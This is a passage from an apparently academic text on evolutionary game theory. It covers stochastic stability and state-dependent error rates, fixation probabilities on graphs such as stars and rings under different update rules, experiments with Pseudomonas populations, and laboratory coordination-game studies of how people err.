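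- If players are spread out in space and linked only to others nearby, Γ stays bounded as the population grows.
- If each player has the same number of links and these are random, Γ grows in proportion to the population, so the wait grows exponentially. This requires that the advantage of A not be too large, and the running game qualifies whenever players have at least three neighbours.
- In "small-world" networks, which add some long-distance links to a grid, the result depends on how quickly the chance of a link falls with distance. If it falls slowly enough, Γ again grows in proportion to the population.

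Having few neighbours is therefore not enough. A player with three neighbours chosen at random from the whole population is in a slow network, while a player on the ring with eight nearby neighbours is in one where the wait does not grow with N. What helps is that the neighbours are also neighbours of one another, so that a small group of A players can support itself while everyone outside plays B. Diseases behave differently, since they tend to spread fastest in well-connected networks. One contact can pass on an infection, but a player who coordinates usually needs several neighbours to change first. (These results are for best replies. Copying rules on networks need a separate analysis.)

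Kreindler and Young warn that a waiting time independent of N can still be too long to matter when noise is extremely low, because even the first error then takes a very long time to occur.

With more noise, the network may not matter much. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2014) show that an innovation spreads widely in any network in fewer than 80 revision periods on average if players use the logit rule, the initial error rate is at least 5% and α is at least 1.5. They also show that, at the same error rate, α above 0.83 is enough for the wait to have some fixed upper limit. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, also derive an upper limit that holds for any network structure.

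With α = 0.5, the running game meets neither condition at a 5% error rate. Kreindler and Young's method gives a guarantee for every network once the error rate is above about 7%. At 10%, the average wait until A's share reaches one half is at most about 63 revisions per player. Players with more links count for more in this share. The limit is for the worst network, and most networks should be faster.

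### Does the answer depend on how errors arise?

So far, errors at all A and all B have been equally likely or have followed the logit rule. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, drop these restrictions. They add mutations to a process with finitely many states and let the mutation rate differ from state to state. They prove that any long-run distribution that is possible without mutation is also the limit of long-run distributions with mutation, for some choice of rates that all go to zero.

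The theorem needs only mild conditions. Mutation must make it possible to get from any state to any other, the process must approach the mutation-free one smoothly as the mutation rates shrink, and only a state's own mutation rate may affect movements out of it. In the running game without errors, a population that is all A or all B stays that way. Any split of probability between these two states is therefore a possible long-run distribution, and suitable error rates that shrink to zero can be chosen to produce each one.

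To see how, suppose that players err at rate ε when the population is in A's basin of attraction and at the lower rate ε^k when it is in B's. Leaving A takes errors by about 60% of players, and leaving B takes errors by about 40%. The two chances are then of order

ε^(0.6N) for leaving A, and ε^(0.4kN) for leaving B.

If 0.4k > 0.6, that is, if k > 1.5, leaving B becomes the rarer event as ε shrinks. B is then selected, even though the payoffs and best replies have not changed.

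The threshold is a little higher in a small population if everyone revises at once. With exactly four A's among ten players, each B player sees four A's and switches to A, while each A player sees only three and switches to B. The next period has six A's, and the one after has ten. It therefore takes four errors to leave B and seven to leave A, so the threshold is 7/4. With ε = 0.05 and k = 2, ten players stay at B for about 124 million periods on average and at A for about 11 million. With equal error rates, they stay at B for about 970 periods.

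A still wins in the limit if the two error rates shrink in a fixed ratio, but real error rates are not zero. With ten players who err 5% of the time at A and 0.5% at B, A's lead in time falls from roughly 12,000:1 to about 1.5:1. In a large population with 5% errors at A, B is ahead if errors at B are below about 1.1%.

Whether people would err less at B depends on why they err, and Bergin and Lipman suggest several reasons why error rates might vary. If errors are experiments, people should experiment less when they are earning a lot, which in the running game makes errors rarer at A and strengthens the original prediction. If errors are miscalculations, they should be more common in complicated situations, which could favour either convention. Experience is a more serious threat to the prediction, because people may stop experimenting once a convention has been in place for a long time,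 making whichever convention came first harder and harder to leave. Bergin and Lipman cite work by the economist Lawrence Blume that finds many possible long-run outcomes when the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it.

### Replies to the theorem

The main replies supply a reason for errors and then work out which equilibrium it selects.

One such reason is the payoff lost by an error, as in Blume's logit rule. In the running game, an error loses 3 at all A and 2 at all B, so when noise is low, the error rate at all A is about the error rate at all B raised to the power 1.5. Error rates vary with the state, as Bergin and Lipman allow, but the variation favours A. The loss falls steadily to zero at the break-even point, so it averages 1.5 on the way out of A and 1 on the way out of B. If we weight each error by the payoff lost, as in the previous section, the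 total is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for leaving A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for leaving B. A's advantage is then 2.25 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 under equal error rates. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) credits Blume with the general result that logit play in two-strategy coordination games concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

Players might also avoid mistakes by taking more care. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, respond to Bergin and Lipman with a model in which controlling mistakes takes effort. In an earlier version, Weibull and van Damme (1998) report that the risk-dominant equilibrium is again selected in two-strategy coordination games.

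A simple example shows why. Suppose that an error loses a player L, and that keeping the error rate down to ε takes effort worth −δ ln ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The player minimises the total, εL − δ ln ε, by choosing ε = δ/L. This is δ/3 at all A and δ/2 at all B. As effort becomes cheaper, the two rates shrink in proportion, so counting errors still gives the right answer, which is A. (A different effort cost produces the logit rule exactly.)

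Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from the assumption that players focus on payoff losses when they choose their error rates, not from control costs. If so, the costly-control model and the logit rule do not provide independent support for risk dominance, because both assume that people are most careful where a mistake would lose the most. People who relax when they are doing well, however much they could lose by a mistake, would behave differently.

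Deviations can also be deliberate. A worker may refuse a customary contract that gives most of the gains to the employer, but is unlikely to hold out for an even worse one. If people deviate only towards conventions they prefer, nobody in the running game deviates from A, since everyone earns 5 there and 3 at B. Deviations from B still occur, so A is selected. When everyone prefers the same equilibrium, this rule selects it even if it is not risk-dominant. When two groups prefer different conventions, the outcome depends on how often each group's members hold out and how many of them must do so to change the convention.

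A wins under each of these models because it is both risk-dominant and better for everyone. In Bergin and Lipman's example, strategy 1 is better for everyone, but strategy 2 is risk-dominant. Players of strategy 1 earn 8 with each other and 0 against strategy 2, while players of strategy 2 earn 6 with each other and 4 against strategy 1. The basins are 40% and 60%, as in the running game.

| How errors arise | Running game | Bergin and Lipman's game |
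| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally often everywhere | A | strategy 2 |
| Logit: less often when they lose more | A | strategy 2 |
| Less often when players take costly care | A | strategy 2 |
| Much less often when everyone earns more (k above 1.5) | A | strategy 1 |
| Only deliberately, towards a preferred convention | A | strategy 1 |

None of the replies refutes the theorem. Bergin and Lipman claimed that the selection of a single equilibrium comes from restrictions on error rates, and that a modeller has to justify those restrictions. They did not claim that all patterns of error are equally plausible. The logit and costly-care models offer a reasonable justification when people notice how much payoff they would lose by making a mistake. Laboratory measurements of errors can help to settle whether people do notice. For the running game the theorem is a modest worry, because only something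 like a long-established B convention would overturn the prediction. In a game like Bergin and Lipman's, however, a claim about stochastic stability means little until the analyst has explained why people deviate.

### What to state with a stochastic stability result

A claim that some equilibrium is stochastically stable should come with:

1. the population size N, and who interacts with whom;
2. the error model, including the error rate, whether it depends on cost or on the current state, and how large a difference between states would reverse the answer;
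3. the expected wait to reach the equilibrium from where the population is now, in periods or revisions per player, and roughly how long one of these takes in practice.

For the running game, such a statement might be: "All ten players interact and revise their strategies every week, and they err 5% of the time, regardless of how much payoff an error loses them. A is stochastically stable. A population now at B should reach A after about 19 years on average, and would then stay there for over 200,000 years." With 100 players and the same errors, the statement would have to be that a population now at B will stay at B.

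## Allowing for who can replace whom: evolution on graphs

In the Moran process, anyone's offspring can replace anyone else. But real offspring often settle near their parents, and people copy those they know. Evolutionary graph theory places each individual on a node of a network, or graph, and lets offspring move only along its links. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) introduced the approach with the following process.

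1. Pick one individual to reproduce, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Pick its offspring's destination. From node i, the offspring goes to node j with probability w_ij.
3. Put the offspring there, in place of the previous occupant.

If all nodes link to one another with equal weight, the fixation probability is the one given by Moran's formula.

### When structure makes no difference

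The temperature of a node is the sum of the weights of the links leading into it. Hotter nodes change occupants more often. In their isothermal theorem, Lieberman and colleagues showed that a newcomer with constant fitness r, among residents with fitness 1, has the same fixation probability as in a well-mixed population if and only if all nodes have the same temperature.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose there are i A's. The weights out of each node add up to 1, so the weights out of the A's nodes total i. If all temperatures are equal, the weights into each node also add up to 1, so the weights into the A's nodes also total i. Links between two A's appear in both totals, and subtracting them leaves equal weight on links from A's to B's and on links from B's to A's. Since each A reproduces r times as often as each B, the next change is r times as likely to add an A as to remove one,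 however the A's are arranged. Hence γ = 1/r at every step, as in Moran's formula.

If all links run both ways and a parent chooses among its neighbours at random, the condition is that every individual has the same number of neighbours. Rings and square lattices without boundaries therefore leave the fixation probability unchanged. EvoLudo's *Moran graphs* gives a more general version, in which the total weight into each node must equal the total weight out but need not be 1.

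### Why a star squares relative fitness

*Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2015) defines an amplifier of selection as a graph on which fitter newcomers are more likely to take over, and less fit ones less likely, than in a well-mixed population. A suppressor of selection does the opposite.

The standard amplifier is the star, in which a central node links to n = N − 1 leaves and the leaves have no other links. Nearly all offspring come from leaves and land in the centre, so the centre changes occupants at almost every step. A leaf changes only when the centre reproduces. If i leaves hold A's, the odds that the centre holds an A rather than a B are therefore about ri to n − i. To gain an A leaf, the centre must hold an A, which must then reproduce onto one of the n − i B leaves. To lose one, the centre must hold a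 B, which must reproduce onto one of the i A leaves. The odds of a gain against a loss are

ri × r(n−i) : (n−i) × i = r² : 1.

On a large star, fitness affects a type's spread both into the centre and out of it, so the fixation probability follows Moran's formula with r² in place of r. For r = 1.1 and N = 100, this raises the probability from 9.1% to about 17%. A star also makes less fit types less likely to take over. With ten nodes and r = 0.9, the chance of takeover is 4.1%, compared with 5.9% in a well-mixed population.

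These figures assume that the newcomer is equally likely to start at any node. On the star with 100 nodes, a newcomer with r = 1.1 has a 17.2% chance of taking over from a leaf but only a 0.2% chance from the centre, where a leaf's offspring usually displaces it before it can reproduce. If newcomers are mutant offspring, 99% of them start in the centre, because leaves send their offspring there. The average chance of takeover is then about 0.4%, far below the well-mixed figure. The neutral benchmark also falls from 1/N to about 0.02%. An analyst therefore needs to know whether new types arise in existing individuals or at birth.

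### A simple suppressor

In a line of N individuals where each sends its offspring only to the right, nothing ever replaces the leftmost individual, so its type eventually fills the line. A newcomer takes over only if it starts in the leftmost position, which has probability 1/N whatever its fitness.

In less extreme versions, a small upstream group sends offspring into a larger downstream group and receives none back. Suppose that ten of 100 individuals are upstream and mix freely with one another. To take over the whole population, a newcomer must start in the upstream group (a 10% chance) and then take over that group. With r = 1.1, its chance of success is 10% of 14.8%, or 1.5%, compared with 9.1% if all 100 mixed freely. With r = 0.9, its chance is 0.6%, about 2,000 times what it would be if all 100 mixed freely.

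Lieberman and colleagues suggest that blood formation works this way, since stem cells produce precursors, which then produce the final cells. They expect long-lived animals to have tissues that suppress selection among cells, which would help prevent cancer. Their other example is a company in which only the chief executive's ideas can spread.

### Birth first or death first

The process so far is birth-death: a parent reproduces first, and its offspring then displaces a neighbour. In a death-birth process, a random individual dies first, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with probabilities proportional to their fitness. The order hardly matters in a large well-mixed population, but on a star it reverses the verdict. For N = 100 and r = 1.1, the chances of takeover are:

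| | Birth-death | Death-birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-mixed population | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Star, random starting node | 17% | 1.1% |
| Star, starting in a leaf | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| Star, starting in the centre | 0.2% | 52% |

Under death-birth, only the centre can fill a vacant leaf, so fitness has no influence there. Fitness matters only when the centre's occupant dies, which happens in one step out of 100. Between those deaths, many leaves die and are replaced by offspring of the centre. The type at the centre therefore has a large advantage regardless of its fitness, which makes the star a strong suppressor of selection.

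In real populations, newborns can displace their neighbours, but individuals also die of natural causes and leave gaps. Dew and Overton (2025) model both kinds of event in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*. With no natural deaths, their model reduces to birth-death, and as the natural death rate grows, it approaches death-birth. They find that, when residents have a birth rate of 1, a large star with N nodes is a suppressor for fitter newcomers whenever the natural death rate exceeds 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000. In a large population, even occasional natural deaths can therefore turn a star from an amplifier into a suppressor.

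The same split appears in random graphs. Hindersin and Traulsen generated these by including each possible link with a fixed probability, and calculated fixation probabilities at several values of r. Under birth-death, almost all the graphs with two-way links were amplifiers, apart from those in which every node had the same number of neighbours. Under death-birth, almost all were suppressors, and none of the graphs they tested with up to 14 nodes was an amplifier. When links could run one way, many graphs were suppressors under birth-death too. A ring of four under death-birth was neither an amplifier nor a suppressor, because it lowers the chance of takeover both at r = 2 (from 42.9% to 42.1%) and at r = 0.5 (from 10.7% to 10.5%).

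These differences are mostly small, because fixation probabilities on random graphs tend to be close to the well-mixed value. *Motion, fixation probability and the choice of an evolutionary process* also states that the findings cover only fairly small networks and processes in which fitness affects reproduction rather than survival. *Evolutionary regime transitions in structured populations* reports that some graphs change category as r changes.

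### How strong can amplification be?

Lieberman and colleagues described families of graphs, such as the "superstar", on which any fitter newcomer becomes almost certain to take over under birth-death as N grows. Later researchers revised the superstar formula, but other families with this property exist.

Death-birth updating limits the fixation probability on any graph, because a newcomer may die before any of its neighbours do, and its type is then lost however fit it was. If every node has d neighbours, this happens with probability 1/(d+1). *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2020) refines this argument to show that the fixation probability on any graph is at most 1 − 1/(r+1). It concludes that even an amplifying graph stays close to the well-mixed result. This is true for large advantages. At r = 10, the limit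 is 90.9% and the well-mixed figure is 90%. But at r = 1.1, the limit is 52% and the well-mixed figure is 9%, so the theorem alone does not rule out substantial amplification of small advantages.

Tkadlec and colleagues also prove that any amplification under death-birth updating disappears once r is large enough. They cite a family of graphs called fans, which amplifies selection up to an r of about 1.62. A fan is a star whose leaves are linked in pairs, with carefully chosen link weights. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* reports a class of structures that amplify selection under both birth-death and death-birth updating, for r between 1 and 1.2. Such structures seem exceptional, since known amplifiers under one order are suppressors under the other.

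### The price in time

With r = 1.1 and N = 100 under birth-death, a successful takeover lasts about 5,600 steps in a well-mixed population, 83,000 on a ring and 350,000 on a star. Takeover is slower on the ring because the number of A's can change only at the two ends of their block, and on the star because a leaf can change type only when the centre reproduces.

Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time*, prove that the process cannot finish asymptotically faster on any amplifier than in a well-mixed population. But they also design structures that raise the fixation probability substantially for only a little extra time. *Exploring and mapping the universe of evolutionary graphs* finds that fixation probability and fixation time are highly correlated across all graphs with ten nodes.

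Amplification is worth the delay only if good newcomers are rare. In the example, a well-mixed population needs 11 of them on average before one succeeds, and a star needs about six. A successful takeover lasts 56 generations in the well-mixed population and 3,500 on the star. If newcomers arise at random nodes, a better type takes over sooner on the star only when good newcomers appear less than about once in 700 generations.

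### Games on graphs

The isothermal theorem does not cover games, because in a game a player's fitness depends on who its neighbours are. Lieberman and colleagues show this with a one-way ring, where everyone sends offspring to the right and plays only one neighbour. If players in the running game (N = 100, fitness equal to payoff) play the neighbour on their right, the A at the front of a block of A's earns 1 against a B, while the B just behind the block earns 2 against an A. The block therefore tends to shrink, and a lone A has practically no chance of taking over. If they play the neighbour on their left, the front A earns 5 once there are two A's, while the B behind the block earns 3. A lone A then takes over about 12% of the time, compared with 2 in 10 billion in a well-mixed population.

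Most work on graph games concerns cooperation. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and gives that neighbour a benefit b, while a defector pays and gives nothing. (Here b and c are not the payoffs in the running game's table.) Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) that on large graphs where everyone has k neighbours, weak selection under death-birth updating favours cooperation if b/c > k.

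The reason is that offspring cluster. When selection is weak, the population quickly reaches a state in which neighbours tend to be of the same type. Suppose an individual dies, and a cooperator and a defector next to the gap compete to fill it. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. This extra neighbour gives it b, while cooperating with all k neighbours costs it kc, so the cooperator has the higher payoff if b > kc.

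Birth-death updating never favours cooperation in this game, because individuals compete with their immediate neighbours for space, so helping a neighbour strengthens a rival. Under death-birth updating, the individuals next to an empty site compete to fill it, and they are often two steps apart. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, mix the two rules and find that any fixed share of death-birth steps lets cooperation succeed at some ratio of benefit to cost. They therefore regard pure birth-death as the special case, and warn that results based on it may not hold if the update rule changes slightly.

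For other two-strategy games, Corina Tarnita and colleagues showed in 2009 that a single number σ, the structure coefficient, can summarise the graph and the update rule. Under weak selection, A has a higher fixation probability than B if

σa + b > c + σd,

where a, b, c and d are again the payoffs in the table. A larger σ gives more weight to meetings between players of the same type. In a well-mixed population σ is 1 − 2/N. The running game needs σ > 1/2, which again gives the threshold of N = 4. On a large graph with k neighbours each, σ is (k+1)/(k−1) under death-birth and 1 under birth-death.

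Structure can therefore change which type wins. In the variant where B earns 4 rather than 2 against A, B wins in a large well-mixed population, and A needs σ > 1.5 to win. Under death-birth updating, A wins when each individual has four neighbours (σ = 1.67), and B wins when each has six (σ = 1.4).

### A method for any graph

The rules above assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours. In 2017, Benjamin Allen and colleagues published a method for weak selection under death-birth on any graph. As Allen, Lippner and Nowak explain in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, it relies on the coalescence times of random walks. To find a coalescence time, trace two individuals' ancestors back through the network, moving one lineage at a time to a random neighbour, until they meet. A short time means that the two are likely to be of the same type. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average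 coalescence times for individuals at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. If payoffs are averages over neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂.

The lengths of the walks depend on who competes with whom. A cooperator receives help from neighbours one step away. Its rivals for a vacant site are two steps away, and their helpers are three steps away. Selection can therefore favour cooperation only if cooperators are more common one step away from a cooperator than three steps away.

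On a ring of ten individuals, two that are d places apart have a coalescence time of d(10 − d), which is 9 for d = 1, 16 for d = 2 and 21 for d = 3.

- After one step, the walk is always one place away, so t₁ = 9.
- After two steps, it is back at the start half the time and two places away otherwise, so t₂ = 8.
- After three steps, it is one place away three quarters of the time and three places away otherwise, so t₃ = 12.

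Cooperation therefore requires b/c > 8/(12 − 9), or about 2.67. Everyone has two neighbours, so the rule for large graphs would give a threshold of 2, which is too low for a ring this small.

On a star, a three-step walk always ends at a neighbour, just as a one-step walk does. So t₃ = t₁, and no benefit is large enough to make selection favour cooperation.

Dividing a population into groups can also help cooperators. Pires and Broom find that selection favours cooperation in group games over a wider range of costs and benefits when communities have almost no contact with each other, especially if the communities are small. Much of this advantage remains when neighbouring communities mix more.

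### Tests with bacteria

In experiments, each node is usually a subpopulation, or patch, rather than one individual. Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, used four patches of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In some replicates the patches formed a star with three leaves, and in others every patch exchanged migrants with every other. They put an antibiotic-resistant mutant into one leaf, at about one mutant per 1,000 cells. A low dose of antibiotic gave the mutant an advantage of about 20%. Each day they mixed samples from linked patches and transferred cells to fresh medium.

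The mutant spread faster through the fully connected patches when migration was 20% or 30%, and about equally fast through both networks at 1% and 10%. At 0.01% and below, it spread somewhat faster through the star, but the lead disappeared within days. The star's lead was larger and lasted longer with fewer cells per transfer and more migration into the hub than out of it. The researchers attribute this lead to the hub collecting mutants from the leaf, which makes them less likely to die out by chance before reaching the other leaves.

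*Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* (Abbara, Pagani and colleagues, 2024) points out that 10,000 mutants with a 20% advantage are practically certain to take over on any of these networks. The experiment could therefore reveal differences in speed, which Chakraborty and colleagues set out to measure, but not in fixation probability. In Abbara and colleagues' simulations of the daily growth, dilution and migration, mutants did not spread faster through the star when migration rates were comparable. They suspect that something outside their model caused the difference seen in the experiment.

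In their model, a star whose patches send out as many migrants as they receive has nearly the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population. A star with unequal flows amplifies selection only if migration is very rare and more migrants enter the hub than leave it. With frequent migration, it suppresses selection. They propose an experiment with five patches of about 100 cells each, one of which starts full of slightly fitter mutants. If migration out of the hub is ten times as strong as migration into it, they predict the mutants will take over in 38% of trials on the star and 86% on a fully connected network. On the star, the chance is 96% if the mutants start in the hub and 23% if they start in a leaf. About 16 replicates of each network should be enough to detect the overall difference between the two networks.

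In a later experiment, mutations arose spontaneously. Chakraborty and Kassen (2026), in *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, followed 64 sets of four patches for about 100 generations in a low dose of antibiotic. They compared stars with fully connected patches at two population sizes and two migration rates, with eight replicates per combination. On the stars, migration into the hub was three times as strong as migration out. In the smaller populations, stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as fully connected patches. The difference was clear for the density that the bacteria reached (p < 0.01) and borderline for their growth rate (p = 0.06). The larger populations showed no detectable difference.

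Even the "small" populations had an effective size of about 100,000. Chakraborty and Kassen suggest that stars helped when beneficial mutations were scarce, by protecting them from chance loss and reducing competition between them. Sequencing gave some support for this. Separate small stars were more likely to have mutations in the same genes than separate small fully connected populations. Stars also carried fewer competing mutations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

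The result does not match either standard theory. Wright–Fisher models with migration predict no benefit from a star, while the Moran process on a star predicts much slower takeovers than the experiment suggests. The result also differs from most earlier microbial experiments, in which spatial structure slowed adaptation. Speed of adaptation depends on the supply of mutations, their chance of fixation and the time they take to spread, so measuring it cannot by itself confirm the r² formula. Neither *Pseudomonas* experiment measured a fixation probability, and anyone who applies the formula to a real star-shaped population is still relying on theory.

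## Comparing the predictions with laboratory coordination games

Stochastic stability describes behavior over an indefinitely long run, and no laboratory session lasts that long. Experiments can still show which equilibrium a group reaches, whether it ever leaves, how group size matters, and how often people depart from the best reply. These error rates are especially useful because they are inputs to the waiting-time formulas.

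The running example would make a poor experiment because nearly every theory predicts A. Experimenters prefer games in which the risk-dominant strategy differs from the one that gives everyone the highest payoff. Raising B's payoff against A from 2 to 4 turns the running example into such a game, a stag hunt.

### Minimum-effort games

In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each subject chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

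0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 while another member chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives these results:

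| Treatment | Group size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs as above | 14–16 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Effort costs nothing | 14–16 | 84% chose effort 7 at once, 96% by round five |
| Cost restored | 14–16 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Same partner every round | 2 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| New partner every round | 2 | no clear trend |

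Counting errors correctly predicts the outcome in the large groups. A single error can start a group of 15 moving down from effort 7, while moving up from effort 1 takes 14 simultaneous errors. The lowest effort is therefore stochastically stable. In a fixed pair, one error can start a move in either direction, so counting errors does not favor either direction.

Group size also affects what people can reasonably expect of one another. Suppose each person independently chooses effort 7 with probability 95%. Both members of a pair then do so 90% of the time, but all members of a group of 15 do so only 46%.

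Best replies alone did not cause the decline in the large groups, because the minimum would never fall if everyone moved towards the previous minimum and nobody went below it. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that subjects above the minimum moved only part of the way towards it on average, but their responses varied enough for the minimum to fall in nine of the 13 cases where it was not yet at 1. Only 2% of subjects chose effort 1 in the first round.

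This fits stochastic stability and imitation equally well. In any mixed group, players who choose lower effort earn more than those who choose higher effort, so the Moran and Fermi rules also push effort down.

The results from fixed pairs are harder to explain. If one partner chooses 7 and the other chooses 6, the first earns $1.10 and the second earns $1.20. Copying the higher earner would therefore lower effort, as in the two-player public goods game in Foster and colleagues' objection. Yet most pairs climbed to 7. Crawford suggests that these subjects hoped to influence their partner's future choices. Models of imitation and models of best reply to the last round both leave out this motive, so both may fail when two or three competitors know they will meet again.

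In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of players in repeated games where players could collude. They confirmed that a model based on uncertainty about what others will do predicts when collusion is likely to succeed. When they removed that uncertainty with an explicit coordination device, the model no longer predicted which equilibrium players selected. A forecast for people who cannot communicate may therefore fail when communication is possible.

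### Stag hunts and the size of the stakes

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared stag hunts that differed in the optimisation premium, which is how much more the best reply earns than the other strategy. In a large population playing the running game, the premium is the size of 5x − 2, where x is the share of A's. Doubling every payoff doubles the premium but leaves the break-even point at 40%, and under the logit and Fermi rules it has the same effect as doubling β. Varying the premium can therefore test whether stronger incentives act like stronger selection.

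Their design changed the relative riskiness of the two strategies along with the premium. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates riskiness from the premium in three stag hunts, measuring riskiness by the range of payoffs each strategy can give. Changing relative riskiness at a constant premium sharply changed how often subjects chose the risk-dominant strategy, but raising the premium at constant relative riskiness had no effect.

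This neither supports nor refutes the theories in which errors depend on stakes. A higher premium should make people who expect others to play A more likely to choose A, and people who expect B more likely to choose B. These two effects can cancel out in the overall frequencies. A better test would record what subjects expected, or at least what they had just seen others do.

### Why the starting point often decided the outcome

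In 1991, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported a similar experiment in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. In the main treatment, each of the nine subjects earned $0.60 plus $0.10 times the median, minus $0.05 times the square of the distance between their own effort and the median. Across the median treatments, groups nearly always converged to the equilibrium at their first-round median within five or ten rounds.

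A group at one effort level stays there unless about half its members move in the same direction. If each of nine people errs 5% of the time, at least five err together only about once in 30,000 rounds. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the long run from seeing no group leave in ten rounds. Crawford shows that when payoffs depend on the median, as they do here, every equilibrium keeps positive long-run probability, so stochastic stability doesn't favour any one of them.

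Another possible explanation for such persistence, raised by Al-Ubaydli, is that some groups may contain more risk-averse people, who would choose low efforts in every round whatever had happened before. Such a group would keep returning to a bad equilibrium because of its members' risk aversion rather than its history. An experimenter has to assign starting points at random to separate the two explanations.

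The minimum-effort experiment came close to this by making effort free for five rounds. Almost everyone moved to effort 7, but effort collapsed again once the cost returned.

Changing the procedure can also change where play starts. In a 1993 experiment by the same researchers, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. All eight groups reached the efficient equilibrium within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups that played the same game without an auction settled on inefficient equilibria. According to Crawford, a high price shows that the winners expect high efforts, because they would not pay it otherwise.

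In Crawford's model, subjects respond to each result with individual random variation, which shrinks as they learn to predict one another. His estimates suggest that this variation falls steadily to zero. The group then settles permanently on one equilibrium, and the theory can give only the probability of each. Stochastic stability instead assumes that errors continue forever at a fixed rate, however small.

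The long-run outcome depends on how fast the error rate ε falls. In the running example, where ten players all revise at once, the chance of leaving B in any one round is roughly 210ε⁴ when ε is small. If ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds played, the sum of these probabilities over all future rounds is finite, so departures from B eventually stop and the population may stay there forever. If ε falls no faster than t^(−1/4), the sum is infinite and a population at B always leaves again.

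### How people err

Two experiments measured errors directly. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 students and 200 rounds. Each student chose between two actions, called X and Y here, and earned points for matching the other players' choices, averaged over all 19 of them. The students were in two groups. The larger group preferred to coordinate on X and the smaller group on Y. In the first of three games, 11 students earned 0.57 for a match on X and 0.43 for one on Y, while the other nine earned 0.33 and 0.67.

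There were three equilibria: all X, all Y, and a middle one in which each group chose its favourite. Lim and Neary picked the payoffs so that different kinds of error would select different equilibria:

| Game | Group sizes | Equally likely errors | Logit errors | Only towards one's favourite | Where play settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 and 9 | all Y | all Y | all Y | all Y |
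| 2 | 12 and 8 | all X | all X | all Y | all X |
| 3 | 15 and 5 | all X | all Y | all Y | all X |

Populations did leave equilibria, moving from one basin of attraction to another between five and 27 times per session. Most of these moves were probably easy, since the middle equilibrium in game 1 is only two or three errors from either neighbour. In all but one session, populations that went from one uniform equilibrium to the other passed through the middle basin.

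In all three games, play settled where equally likely errors would lead, but this is weaker support for that assumption than it seems. All four sessions of game 1 began near the middle equilibrium. If sessions of the other two games also began there, they were already much closer to all X than to all Y, and might have gone to all X under almost any kind of error.

Some errors were more likely than others. Subjects chose the best reply to the previous round about 92% of the time. Depending on the game and the group, they deviated in 1% to 9% of choices when the best reply was their favourite action, and in 13% to 79% when it was not. Those who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for everyone else. Some said afterwards that they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current state. Errors also became rarer over the 200 rounds.

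Lim and Neary conclude that deviations depend on what the best reply earns but not on what the deviation earns. They found no session in which subjects responded to both payoffs as the logit rule requires.

There is some reason to doubt this conclusion. For a given subject with a given best reply, the two payoffs always change together. In game 1, each extra player who chooses X raises a larger-group member's payoff from X by 0.03 and lowers the payoff from Y by about 0.023. Separating the two effects therefore requires comparing groups, or cases with different best replies, which also differ in other ways. Lim and Neary's estimates also show the effect of the best reply's payoff clearly in game 3 and in the pooled data, but not in the totals for games 1 and 2.

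Errors towards one's favourite are also usually the cheaper errors. When everyone else chooses X in game 1, deviating loses a member of the larger group 0.57 and a member of the smaller group 0.33. With X as the best reply, the two groups deviated 2.3% and 20.9% of the time. A logit rule that gives 2.3% at a loss of 0.57 would give about 10% at a loss of 0.33. So cost could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. (The calculation is rough because the observed rates include rounds in which not everyone else chose X.)

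Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, had subjects play coordination games on networks. Of the subjects' decisions, 96% were best replies to the previous round, and errors were less frequent when they reduced the subject's payoff more. This supports models with cost-dependent errors, such as the logit rule. They also found signs of trial and error and differences between individuals, but little clustering of errors in time or space.

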